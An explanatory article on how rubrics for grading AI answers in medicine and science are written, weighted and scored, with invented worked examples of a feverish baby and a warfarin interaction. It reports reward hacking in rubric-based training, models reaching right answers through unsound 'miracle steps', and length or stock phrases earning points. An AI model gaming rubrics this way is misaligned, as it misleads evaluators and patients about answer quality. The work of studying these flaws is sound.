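# Rubrics for grading AI answers in medicine and science: how criteria are written, and when they reward surface features

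## How a rubric turns an answer into a score

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. Each criterion is a checkable statement about the answer, for example that it tells the patient to see a doctor today, and a grader marks it as met or not met. The grader can be a physician or a scientist, but it is usually a language model, the same kind of system that wrote the answer. A formula then combines the verdicts and weights into one number, the rubric score.

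Much of the medical work on rubrics builds on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation. Researchers have since applied the same method to scientific questions, law and finance.

### Why an answer key is not enough

An exam question with one right answer needs no rubric, because a short program can grade it. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, NAVER, 2026) describes such a program, used to train a medical model. It lowercases the final answer, removes everything except letters and digits, and returns 1 if the result matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Two names for the same disease can differ in spelling or wording, so for questions that call for a diagnosis, the team had to add a language model to check the failed matches.

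The problem is worse with a patient's open question. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that string matching fails because an open answer can take many forms and still be clinically correct. Using a real doctor's reply as the key does not help much either. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, uses such replies only as raw material for criteria, because several different replies can be appropriate at the same point in a consultation. Physicians revise or remove any criterion that sticks too closely to what the original doctor happened to write. Open scientific questions raise the same difficulty because an answer has to be factually right, complete, relevant and well reasoned, and no single string can capture all of that.

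Exams also no longer separate the best models. OpenEvidence, a company that sells medical AI, claims that its model Darwin correctly answered all 660 questions of MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and that three competitors scored between 99.1% and 99.7% (TechTarget, *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*). A high exam score also doesn't guarantee a high score on conversations. In the KMed Team's comparison of models that reason before answering, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best result on a hard multiple-choice exam (71.27%) but one of the worst on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench (23.14 out of 100).

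Having physicians read every answer quickly becomes expensive. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) explains that rubrics are attractive because physicians write the weighted criteria once and a model can then apply them to any number of answers.

### Comparing models and training them

One use of the resulting score is to compare models. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ranked 22 models on five benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations in which clinicians put questions to a model. Each model answered every question eight times, for a total of 4,200 graded answers per model. The study left out the original HealthBench because that benchmark's scores did not distinguish well enough between eight models in a trial.

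A ranking of this kind uses average scores, which hide differences between specialties. On HealthBench Professional, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 49.5 in internal medicine and 30.0 in psychiatry, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.0 and 70.2. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found smaller gaps on the original HealthBench, where scores on mental health conversations differed from overall scores by between −0.034 and +0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 26.8% of those conversations concerned postpartum depression and only 0.9% concerned psychosis, so a decent mental health score there would be very weak evidence of how well a model handles psychosis.

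The other purpose is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, and each answer receives a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-rewarded ones more likely. Rubric-based training uses the rubric score as the reward.

According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), researchers first built rubrics to evaluate models and only later used them as rewards. In an early example of rubrics used as rewards, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and the training procedure updated the model based on the results. In this family of methods, the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. The KMed Team's version subtracts the average of those other rewards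 from the answer's own reward, then divides by their spread. Two answers to the same question with equal rubric scores are therefore encouraged or discouraged equally, even if their content is very different.

The KMed Team trained a model on simulated consultations using rubric criteria written by language models, then tested it against the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. After training, the version that reasons before answering scored 51.48 on HealthBench Hard, up from 23.80 for the starting model.

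A bad criterion distorts scores when a rubric is used to compare existing models, but it does more damage in training, where the model repeatedly receives faulty rewards and changes in response. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the model moves away from the quality the reward was meant to measure.

### From verdicts to points

The documentation for Inspect Evals' open-source version of *HealthBench* gives an example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, and that she is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. The rubric for grading the model's reply has four criteria with positive weights, such as "Provides safety monitoring instructions" (+7), and two with negative weights, such as "Fabricates additional clinical information" (−8).

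The grading model receives the conversation and one criterion, and returns a verdict on that criterion alone. This is repeated for each criterion, so grading one conversation can take 10 to 20 calls to the model. In the example, the reply meets all four positive criteria and neither of the negative ones, so it earns 22 of 22 points.

Whoever writes the rubric sets the weights. HealthBench weights run from −10 to +10. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for law and finance, adopts the same range and defines what the numbers mean. Its experts first chose one of six levels for each criterion, then a number within that level. Weights of 8 to 10 are for criteria an answer must meet to address the question, 4 to 7 for those that strengthen the answer, and 1 to 3 for those that are nice to have. The negative levels mirror these ranges, with −8 to −10 for errors that make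 an answer invalid, harmful or unethical.

HealthBench combines these numbers as follows:

**score = (sum of the weights of all met criteria) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)**

A met criterion with a negative weight lowers the numerator but doesn't change the denominator, so an answer can score below 0, though never above 1. The evaluator averages the scores of all conversations to get the model's overall result, and sets it to 0 if the average is negative. Each conversation counts equally in that average, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes, regardless of how many criteria its rubric has.

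### A constructed example: the feverish baby

Suppose a parent writes that their baby, a few weeks old, feels hot, and asks what to do. The question, rubric and answers in this example are invented, but the medical guidance is real. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde warns in *Fever / High Temperature (Babies aged under 3 months)* that fever at this age is much more likely to come from a serious infection than fever in an older child. It says a healthcare professional should see every such baby, unless the baby was vaccinated in the last 48 hours. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, puts children under three months with a temperature of 38°C or higher in a high-risk group for serious illness. The NHS's *fever in children* tells parents not to give aspirin to anyone under 16.

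Answer A only tells the parent to have the baby examined today. Answer B asks for the baby's exact age and temperature, advises fluids and lists warning signs, but never tells the parent to have the baby examined. A third answer repeats B and also recommends giving aspirin.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | B with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises same-day medical assessment | +10 | met | not met | not met |
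| Asks age and temperature | +5 | not met | met | met |
| Advises fluids | +3 | not met | met | met |
| Lists warning signs | +2 | not met | met | met |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | not met | not met | met |
| **HealthBench formula** | | 10/20 | 10/20 | 2/20 |
| **Avoidance formula** (below) | | 18/28 | 18/28 | 10/28 |

The positive weights add up to 20. A earns 10 points from one criterion and B earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points from three, so both score 0.50 on these criteria, although B leaves out the instruction the parent most needs. They tie because additive scoring lets points from one criterion replace points from another. B loses 8 points for the aspirin, which lowers its score to 0.10.

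An average score can depend on whether negative scores are set to zero before or after averaging. An answer that recommends aspirin and meets no other criterion scores −8/20, or −0.40. The average of that score and Answer A's is 0.05. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives a scoring procedure that sets each negative score to zero before averaging. Under that procedure, the same two answers average 0.25, and the harmful answer lowers the average no more than a blank one would.

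### Giving credit for errors avoided

A second common formula also awards points for every negative item that the answer stays clear of. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define their training reward this way:

**score = (positive weights of met criteria + size of the negative weights of unmet criteria) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)**

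The result always lies between 0 and 1. In the baby example, the denominator is 20 + 8 = 28. A and B each earn 10 points plus 8 for not recommending aspirin, so they score 18/28, or about 0.64. B with aspirin earns only 10 points and scores 10/28, or about 0.36. A blank answer, which scores 0 under the HealthBench formula, scores 8/28 here, or about 0.29, because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

Akyürek and colleagues get the same quantity by rescaling the HealthBench score so that the worst possible answer gets 0. They wanted separate scores for categories such as legal accuracy, but in some rubrics every criterion in a category is negative, which leaves the HealthBench formula with no positive points to divide by. They also wanted the score to stay the same whether a criterion is worded positively or negatively. If "recommends aspirin" (−8) in the baby rubric becomes "does not recommend aspirin"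 (+8), the medical content is identical, but Answer A's HealthBench score rises from 10/20 to 18/28. The avoidance formula gives 18/28 with either wording.

The two formulas always rank answers to the same question in the same order. In the baby example, the avoidance score equals (20 × the HealthBench score + 8) / 28. This rescaling differs between rubrics, so averages over many questions can diverge. Some training methods subtract the average score of a group of answers and divide by the group's spread, which cancels the rescaling, so the choice of formula matters little for them. When a rubric has no negative weights, both formulas give the same score, the weighted share of criteria met. The training data of Mahmoud and colleagues had no negative weights. Gunjal and colleagues didn't need them because they phrased each pitfall as something the answer avoids.

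Some rubrics give partial credit instead of a yes-or-no verdict. On some of its dimensions, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives full credit for a met criterion, half for a partly met one, nothing for an omission and minus half for an error. One answer in the paper fully met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 35.71 out of 100. It would have scored 14.29 if only fully met criteria had counted.

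Gunjal and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted sum with a single rating. They showed the grader the whole rubric and had it rate the answer from 1 to 10. Models trained on these ratings did best overall in their experiments, ahead of models trained on the weighted sum. However, nobody can trace a rating of 7 back to particular criteria.

### Two ways for a score to be wrong

A rubric score can be wrong because the grader applied the criteria incorrectly or because the criteria don't capture what makes an answer correct. The formulas don't check for either error.

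A grader can misapply a sound criterion. If an answer tells the parent to see a doctor if the fever lasts more than two days, and the grader marks "advises same-day medical assessment" as met, the answer gets 10 points it did not earn. Because graders differ in such judgements, scores from different graders are hard to compare. The KMed Team, who graded with GPT-5-mini, warn that their HealthBench results are not directly comparable with published ones, for which OpenAI used other graders. When Inspect Evals reran the full benchmark with GPT-4o-mini as grader, GPT-4o scored 0.32, as in the original paper, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 instead of 0.16. A rerun also produces new answers, so the grader may not account for the whole gap.

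A rubric's criteria can miss an important error. Suppose Answer A adds that the parent can give the baby ibuprofen in the meantime. The NHS page advises against ibuprofen for babies under three months, but the rubric covers only aspirin, so a perfect grader would still give this answer 10/20. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) notes that a rubric score shows that an answer meets the criteria assessed, not that it is free of clinically important errors. *Are We Grading Properly?* argues that having physicians write the rubric may make each criterion clinically correct without making the whole list a valid measurement.

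Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to test for the two faults separately. To check the grader, they had three stronger models regrade the same answers against the same criteria. To check the criteria, they compared rubric scores with the verdicts of strong models that judged whole answers without seeing any rubric. Replacing the grader can fix the first kind of fault, but not a fault in the criteria, as in the ibuprofen example.

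## How experts write criteria in medicine

HealthBench is the main example of physicians writing rubrics by hand. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and their rubrics for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations contain 48,562 different criteria. The median HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that also has physician-written rubrics.

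Experts follow roughly the same steps everywhere. One expert chooses a question, lists what a good answer must contain or avoid, splits the list into criteria that a grader can check, and gives each one a weight. A second expert then reviews the result.

### Choosing the question

HealthBench's conversations simulate exchanges with patients and clinicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some are synthetic and others come from adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail. OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty.

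Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. According to Inspect Evals, the largest are global health (21.9%) and responding under uncertainty (21.4%), while emergency referrals make up 9.6%. The criteria depend on the theme. In a context-seeking conversation, the user has left out something important and a good answer asks about it. In an emergency conversation, it is a mistake either to fail to send a patient to hospital or to send one there needlessly.

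Other projects base their questions more closely on daily work. The 141 physicians who built ClinConsensus wrote scenarios from experience or adapted real cases after removing identifying details. For the law and finance benchmark PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues asked professionals for questions that they or their clients would care about, and discouraged exam-style questions. They also encouraged contributors to hint at the relevant country, partly because experts agree on criteria more easily when they know which law applies. In medicine, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) similarly found, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of physicians disagreeing about whether an answer met a criterion.

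### Listing what a good answer contains

One way to write the criteria is to start from an ideal answer and break it into separate criteria. The contributor guidelines for *GIM* (2026), a general reasoning benchmark, recommend this and say the rubric should be complete enough for a reader to reconstruct the answer from it alone.

HealthBench sorts its criteria into five groups, called axes. Inspect Evals lists the share of criteria in each axis, and *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes what each covers.

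| Axis | Share of criteria | What the criteria check |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% | The answer leaves out nothing essential |
| Accuracy | 33% | Facts are right, and doubtful ones carry a caution |
| Context awareness | 16% | The answer suits this user and place, and asks for missing details |
| Communication quality | 8% | The user can follow it |
| Instruction following | 4% | It does what the user asked, within the limits of safety |

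HealthBench's criteria also cover things to avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied them to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Of the 41,180 criteria involved, 28,962 (about 70%) described content to show and 12,218 described content to avoid. Each summary had between 2 and 48 criteria.

Most of HealthBench's 41,180 criteria apply to only one conversation, but 6,152 (15%) are uses of 34 consensus criteria shared across conversations. The consensus criteria cover behaviour on which physicians strongly agree, such as referring an emergency, and at least one applies in 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations. Shared criteria let researchers compare the same behaviour across many questions. ClinConsensus also uses both kinds, with more shared criteria in simple cases and more specific ones in complex cases.

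In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues found that short lists of criteria missed core content, while long ones included minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so they settled on exactly 30. Yet when physicians answered 285 of the cases, their answers met on average only 10.19 of the 30 criteria. Physicians working without AI had a similarly low score on HealthBench, 0.13.

Those physicians may have missed things that mattered, but a list of everything an ideal answer could include probably also contains much that a good doctor would leave out. Experts in *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, wrote answers averaging 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A rubric that rewards completeness will tend to favour the longer answer, whether or not the patient needs the extra words.

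### Splitting the list into criteria

A note such as "covers safety" is no use to a grader, who has to answer yes or no. Akyürek and colleagues gave PRBench's experts five rules for turning notes into criteria. Their rules are for law and finance, but they carry over to medicine:

- Each criterion is correct.
- Criteria don't overlap, and together they cover a perfect answer.
- Each criterion tests one thing.
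- Most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it.
- It contains all the information needed to grade the answer.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses criteria that clinicians wrote under similar rules. Each criterion describes one expected or prohibited behaviour, and no medical claim counts twice.

The table applies four rules for writing criteria to the previous section's example of the feverish baby. The wording is invented. The last rule, against outside searches, is not on PRBench's list.

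| Rule | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| One point per criterion | Advises same-day assessment and fluids | (1) Advises same-day medical assessment. (2) Advises fluids. |
| All needed facts inside | States the temperature that counts as high-risk at this age | States that 38°C or higher is high-risk in a baby under three months |
| Specific wording | Gives sensible advice about medicines | Tells the parent not to give aspirin |
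| No outside search | Names a medicine to avoid at this age | Names aspirin or ibuprofen as a medicine to avoid at this age |

Each criterion should test only one thing, because neither "met" nor "not met" accurately describes an answer that does half of what a criterion requires. Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce a HealthBench rubric for a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. One criterion, worth 8 points, reads "Recommends and provides specific dosing for factor replacement", meaning replacement of the clotting protein that the patient lacks. An answer that recommended the treatment but gave no dose got 0 points, the same as an answer that never mentioned the treatment. Separate criteria for the recommendation and the dose would have distinguished the two answers.

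PRBench's experts didn't always follow this rule. A sample finance rubric awards 10 points for stating all four steps of a response plan, so an answer with three steps gets none of those points. Another criterion in the same rubric requires at least two items from a list of six, which tests breadth without requiring every item.

**A criterion should contain every fact needed to grade it.** The guidelines in *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, give this rule because the grader sees only the answer and one criterion at a time. Their bad example is "States that the P/E is equivalent to 22.2x" (P/E is the ratio of share price to earnings per share). The improved version adds the company, T-Mobile USA, and the year, 2024. Some graders aren't allowed to fill such gaps even if they know the subject. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen,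 Qiu and colleagues (2026) told their grading model not to use outside knowledge. The haemophilia criterion also breaks this rule, because it asks for a specific dose without stating the right one. A grader who doesn't know the dose might accept any number.

GIM's guidelines replace "The response is clearly formatted to be easy to read" with "Uses a bullet-point list". Graders will agree more often on the second version, but it tests something narrower, since an answer with bullets can be hard to read and one without them can be clear. Making a criterion easier to check can therefore reward a surface feature, which is a property such as formatting that earns points without correct substance.

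Specific wording also has to match the strength of the evidence. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark*, clinicians distinguished "suggestive of", "should be considered", "highly suspicious for" and "diagnostic of". If the findings only suggest a disease, a criterion that requires a definite diagnosis would penalize the more careful answer.

**No outside search.** *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tells a model that drafts rubrics to write criteria that can be checked without an outside search. Its bad example asks for any winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, and its good example lists the three names. The rule is similar to the previous one about facts, but it covers questions with several right answers. It works best when the list is complete. A physician who lists three acceptable antibiotics may forget a fourth, and an answer that recommends the fourth then fails.

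The haemophilia rubric shows why PRBench forbids overlapping criteria, which count the same thing twice. The rubric gives +10 for telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences and −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. It also gives +7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation, and the dosing criterion brings the positive total to 25. An answer that only recommends fluids scores (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12. If it also opens by telling the user to call for help, it scores 17/25, or 0.68. That one sentence adds 20 points, twice the largest weight the scale allows.

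The two criteria overlap, but together they distinguish an early call for help from a late one and from none at all. An answer that calls for help only in its last paragraph misses the +10 but avoids the −10, and scores 7/25, or 0.28. A physician may well want that distinction for a patient who could bleed to death, but should set the weights knowing that leaving out the call makes a difference of 20 points, not 10.

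### Setting the weights

HealthBench and PRBench both weight criteria from −10 to +10. Akyürek and colleagues say that choosing a severity level before a number makes PRBench's weights less noisy. The *Chasing the Tail* instructions use a simpler scale from 1 to 3. A criterion gets a 3 if an answer that fails it would be completely wrong or would frustrate the user.

In WHBench, an answer gains 6 points for meeting a key safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for a formatting failure. Zheng and colleagues chose to weight their 30 criteria equally. They acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is, and they leave weighting and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. In their average score, an answer loses 1/30 for omitting the one urgent instruction, the same as for omitting a small detail.

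How much a criterion counts also depends on the other weights in the rubric. Ten points are half the score if the positive weights add up to 20, but a sixth if they add up to 60. Every minor criterion that a physician adds for completeness therefore makes the vital ones count for less, unless their weights rise too. HealthBench Professional, the later set of clinicians' questions, accounts for answer length separately by adjusting the finished score, as *InclusionMed* describes.

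### Rewriting a vague criterion: the warfarin interaction

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is about to start the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both can cause dangerous bleeding. A physician's first draft of the rubric has one criterion for this risk, worth 11 points: "Handles the warfarin interaction appropriately."

The draft breaks most of the rules above. It doesn't name the antibiotic or define appropriate handling, and it covers both noticing the danger and acting on it. If an answer only mentions the interaction, a lenient grader may give it all 11 points and a strict one none.

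The physician can replace it with three criteria. An answer meets the first if it names the danger, and the second if it recommends either a different antibiotic or an early check of the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The third is negative and applies if the answer claims that no monitoring is needed. The weights here are invented, and so is the one-week limit, which is a placeholder for the limit the physician would set.

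The table shows the grades for three answers. The first only warns that the two drugs interact and can cause bleeding. The second adds that the patient should have an INR check in four days. The third gives the same warning as the first but claims that a short course needs no monitoring.

| Criterion | Weight | Bare mention | Mention and INR check | Mention and false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
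| States that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause bleeding in someone taking warfarin | +3 | met | met | met |
| Recommends a different antibiotic, or an INR check within one week | +8 | not met | met | not met |
| States that no monitoring is needed | −8 | not met | not met | met |
| **Score** | | 3/11 = 0.27 | 11/11 = 1.00 | −5/11 = −0.45 |

A bare mention satisfies only the first criterion. Under the original wording, it could have earned full marks without telling anyone what to do.

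The second criterion follows the rule of one point per criterion despite its "or", because changing the antibiotic and checking the INR are two ways of protecting the patient from bleeding. The time limit matters because a grader could reasonably accept a check after three weeks as "soon". An answer that doesn't mention monitoring only misses the second criterion's 8 points, while one that falsely reassures the patient also incurs the negative criterion's penalty.

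Splitting the criterion would have helped little if the weights had been wrong. If the physician had given 8 points for naming the danger and 3 for acting on it, an answer that only named the danger would have earned 8 of 11 points, a score of 0.73. Under PRBench's severity levels, the action would get the 8 points, because the answer fails without it.

### Second review

After an author finished a PRBench rubric, a second expert edited it and sent back comments, and an automated check looked for breaches of the writing rules. The project team also reviewed a random sample by hand. Experts who had not written the task then judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and they agreed that it was 93.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the existing criteria are sound, but it does not test whether any are missing, because the reviewers judged only the criteria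 already written.

Medical projects divide the work of writing and checking criteria in different ways. For ClinConsensus, a physician other than the author reviewed every case. Senior clinicians later audited about 20% of the cases that remained after screening, checking whether each rubric was correct, necessary and in line with guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark* split the work among 14 clinicians: two set the scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. Anyone with a direct conflict of interest over a criterion, such as one involving a model under test, took no part in the final decision on that criterion.

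Physicians also used HealthBench's consensus criteria to grade answers. Borgohain and Mariathas count 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, who did not always agree with one another. That dataset covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so it can't show how reliably physicians would apply the far more numerous criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

### Writing blind or tuning to failures

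Projects disagree about whether the people who write criteria should see any answers first.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark covering chat, coding, science and safety, with rubrics of 2 to 10 yes-or-no items. Annotators wrote the rubrics from the instruction alone, without seeing any answers. They included requirements that the instruction only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts.

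One reason to write criteria blind is that a writer who has just read a fluent answer may mistake its contents for requirements. If the answer about the feverish baby includes a neat table of temperatures, a physician who has seen it might add a criterion for giving temperature ranges. Every later answer without them would then lose points, although the parent only needs to know that a doctor should see the baby today. Criteria written blind can't favour a particular model's habits in this way, and they stay the same when new models appear.

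*Chasing the Tail* uses GPT-4.1 to write rubrics and gives it a rule of thumb that the model being graded should fail about half of the criteria. After a first draft, GPT-4.1 receives pairs of strong answers and instructions to write criteria that separate them. The same reasoning applies to physicians who write rubrics, because a rubric can't be used to rank good answers if they all meet every criterion.

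In a medical example from the paper, a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye develops chills and double vision. The diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous clot in a vein behind the eyes. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro make this diagnosis and call it an emergency, and each scores 18/20 on the original rubric. The revised rubric gives 2 points for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and 1 point for noting that other nerves may be affected. One answer meets both criteria and the other meets neither, so their scores become 25/27 and 22/27.

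The imaging criterion is an improvement, because a doctor would want to know that one answer left out the confirming scan. The revision also added 3 points for avoiding an incorrect main diagnosis, on top of the 3 points for giving the correct one, so the rubric now counts the diagnosis twice. The only criterion that both answers failed in either version gives 2 points for a medical disclaimer or advice to seek care, which either answer could earn with one stock sentence.

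Tied scores matter most in training. In the theoretical model in *Chasing the Tail*, the weight training gives an answer grows exponentially with its score, so mistakes in ranking the best answers do far more damage than mistakes in ranking poor ones. A reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly works almost as well as a perfect one once training has moved the model some distance from its starting point. In the paper's health experiment, a model trained on the first-draft rubrics scored 0.300 on HealthBench. Refining the rubrics with four varied pairs of strong answers raised the score to 0.351, but refining them with one pair of weaker answers lowered it to 0.291. Writing sharper criteria seems to require seeing very good answers.

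Shen and colleagues compared the two methods more directly. They asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two answers in JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. It chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with criteria drafted from the question alone, and 66.8% with criteria drafted after reading eight sample answers. Criteria drafted after reading answers also did better than those drafted from the question alone in the other three combinations of grader and test set, but in all three, using no rubric was slightly better than either. The criteria were again written by models, and physicians may be better at working out from the question alone what an answer needs.

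Tuning can remove important criteria, a drawback that these experiments don't measure. A criterion that every current model meets doesn't separate them, but it may be the most important one in the rubric. If all models now tell the parent to have the baby examined today, a writer aiming for a 50% failure rate would be tempted to drop that criterion, and the rubric would no longer penalize a later model that stopped giving the advice. Failure rates also depend on which models the writer tested.

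ClinConsensus avoids part of this problem by dropping whole cases instead of individual criteria. Its experts graded answers from three models and excluded cases with scores above 50%, which left the criteria in the remaining cases intact. As a result, the benchmark's scores describe performance on cases selected for being hard. The 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, and would presumably have done better on ordinary consultations.

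The two methods can be combined. The RubricBench annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, and the team then checked that the finished criteria could separate good answers from bad ones. For a medical rubric, it is safer to write the essential criteria before reading any answers and to keep them no matter how many models meet them. The physician can then read strong answers to find distinctions that the first draft missed, and add only those that would matter to the patient.

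## Rubrics for scientific answers and research work

The rules for writing a good criterion in medicine also apply in science, but research work adds difficulties. A solution can reach the right final answer through invalid reasoning. A research plan has no known outcome to compare it with, and an attempt to replicate a published experiment has so many parts that its rubric can need thousands of criteria.

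### Right answers with unsound derivations

In competition mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a key. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that depended only on that comparison, and found many solutions with a correct answer and an unsound derivation. For example, one question asks for a probability as a fraction m/n and takes m + n as the answer. The correct probability is 7/22. A solution that reaches 9/20 through faulty logic still earns the full reward, because 7 + 22 and 9 + 20 both equal 29.

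Four annotators sorted the faults into six types:

| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | After confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
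| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Miracle steps probably come partly from memory. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. The model could apparently reach many of these answers without the derivation, perhaps because it had seen the problems before, but the evidence is only correlational.

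Larger models from 2025 also reached correct answers through unsound derivations. The team picked 32 problems on which the small model's correct answers had all come from faulty reasoning. The derivation was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. These problems seem especially easy to answer with shortcuts, so the rates would presumably be lower on ordinary problems.

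To reward the derivation as well, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point rubric for each problem. The number of criteria varies, but the instructions suggest 1 point for stating the goal and strategy, 6 for the calculations and 3 for drawing the conclusion. Each rubric must allow any valid method. In the sample problem, a student must prove that a quadrilateral is a square. Showing that its four sides are equal can't earn all the calculation points, because that is also true of a rhombus. A small model trained to imitate Gemini's scoring then gave each solution a whole number from 0 to 10, which became the training reward.

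The comparison used 1,024 attempts at each problem in AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. The model trained on final answers produced at least one correct and soundly derived solution for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the model trained on rubric scores. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to fuller derivations, in which small slips are more likely.

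Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the derivations were sound. Its verdicts matched those of human experts with an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a grader misses faults or flags sound work.) The comparison with experts showed no bias towards the rubric-trained model. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the rubric format. The team never tested Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics, because this would have taken about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

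The surface feature most likely to earn points here is a named method. An unsound solution can state a sensible strategy, cite the right theorem and end with "therefore", and each of these can satisfy part of the rubric. Mang and colleagues found that 17.6% of the solutions that scored 10 out of 10 had right answers but unsound derivations, though they did not isolate the effect of such phrases.

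Rubric training made the solutions longer, so they checked length. Longer solutions were less likely to be correct and sound (a correlation of −0.24), which they take as evidence that the model wasn't padding its work to gain reward. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because hard problems lead to solutions that are both long and wrong, and because the correlation relates length to correctness, not to the rubric score.

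### Scholarly questions

Answering a question such as how a drug's side effects compare with those of an older drug requires an explanation based on the literature, and hiring experts in every field is too expensive for most benchmarks. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang et al., 2025) uses survey articles instead, because experts have already decided in them what matters about a topic. GPT-4.1-mini turned survey passages into 21,400 questions across 75 fields, with 160,000 criteria, or seven to eight per question. About 61% of the criteria came from the survey text, and the model wrote the rest from the question alone. The pipeline dropped criteria that named papers it could not match in Google Scholar.

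The team asked 31 annotators, nearly all of them PhD students, to check a sample. They thought 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in the answer. But 15 of the 31 worked on language processing and 6 on computer vision, so the check is weak evidence about criteria in chemistry or medicine.

The grader rates from 0 to 4 how fully an answer covers each criterion, and the score is the unweighted average as a percentage. The best result in 2025 was 75.3%, by Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, a system that searches the web over many steps before writing a report.

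About 8% of the criteria require a citation of a particular paper, for example a 2015 study that links endometriosis with cardiovascular risk. An answer can meet such a criterion with a reference that supports nothing in its text, while an answer that cites a newer and better study instead fails. Models seldom meet these criteria. Sonar Deep Research did not fully meet 89.3% of the citation criteria, compared with 52.4% of those about limitations and 51.9% of those about comparisons. Yifei and colleagues measured how often answers met the citation criteria, but not whether the grader would accept a bare reference. The low success rate may mean only that nobody had trained these systems to guess which papers a rubric would name.

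The effect of answer length on scores has been measured directly. The standard instructions ask for 250 words. Without this limit, on 225 questions, Sonar Deep Research's average answer grew from 267 to 1,431 words and its score rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. Another system, o4-mini-deep-research, went from 268 to 595 words and gained 6.7 points. Experts' answers to similar questions average 289 words. The longer answers may well contain more useful content, but the score has no deduction for the extra reading they require.

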